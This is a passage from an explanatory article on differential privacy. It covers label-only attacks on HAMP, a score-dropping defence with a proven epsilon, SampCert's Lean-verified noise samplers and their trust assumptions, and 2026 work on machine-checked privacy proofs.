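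An attack that fails today may succeed once improved. HAMP, a defence without a privacy proof, hides how confident a model is in its answers. Researchers later attacked it using only the predicted labels, which HAMP leaves unchanged. When Modi and colleagues repeated that attack on mislabelled canaries, it had a true-positive rate of 28.5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Modi and colleagues' own defence does have a proof. During training, their program repeatedly drops the examples with the most extreme scores, such as the largest gradients. Each score depends only on the example and the privately trained model, so neighbouring datasets remain neighbours and the proven ε stays at 10. On MNIST with 1,000 models, the measured ε fell from 4.01 to 0.09. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may reduce the leakage or only defeat existing tests. Until someone proves a smaller ε, users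 can rely only on the proven value of 10.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every dataset, and a computer can check each step. The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) lists earlier work that includes CertiPriv, a library for reasoning about differential privacy, and a proof for the Sparse Vector technique. This technique reports which of many statistics exceed a threshold, and the strength of its privacy guarantee depends only on how many do. It is a good candidate for checking because researchers have found mistakes in published versions.

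de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, went further and verified code that runs. Their system, SampCert, has over 12,000 lines of proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. It proves composition and post-processing from first principles for both pure differential privacy and zCDP. It also proves that its programs for discrete Laplace and Gaussian noise produce every value with exactly the right probability.

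The samplers were hard to verify because they repeat a random step until it succeeds, with no fixed limit on the number of rounds. For a basic sampler of this kind, the proof shows that the probability of each output reaches the correct value after a certain number of rounds and then stays there. Verification also made the code easier to speed up. The team proved that two Laplace sampling algorithms produce the same distribution, so the program can switch to whichever is faster. The resulting Gaussian sampler ran more than twice as fast as Canonne and colleagues' own code.

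Amazon Web Services uses SampCert's samplers but had not deployed its verified queries at the time of the paper, so in Amazon's system the proof covers the noise but not the database code that computes the statistics, where a sensitivity mistake could still occur. The proof also assumes that the operating system supplies perfectly random bytes. Running SampCert directly from Lean relies on 57 lines of unverified C++, and Amazon's version relies on a translation into Python. The proofs do not cover running time or samplers that use floating-point numbers.

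Work in 2026 extended the range of checked proofs:

- Haselwarter, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Verification of Differential Privacy in Probabilistic Higher-Order Separation Logic*, address the programming patterns of modern privacy libraries. The code published with their paper includes runnable examples, but without a formal link between those examples and the verified programs.
- *Pure-DP Statistical Query Release at the Conjectured Square-Root Rate* (2026) presents a new method for answering many questions, with Lean proofs of both its privacy and its accuracy.
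- *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) brings Rényi differential privacy into another proof assistant.

Audits are still useful alongside such proofs because they test the whole program, including the parts nobody has verified. But neither method lets outsiders check which program a company actually runs on people's data. The keyboard training system that Daly and colleagues announced in October 2026 addresses this with trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can give outsiders cryptographic evidence of the code running in them. Outsiders still have to trust the hardware, and the code still has to be correct.
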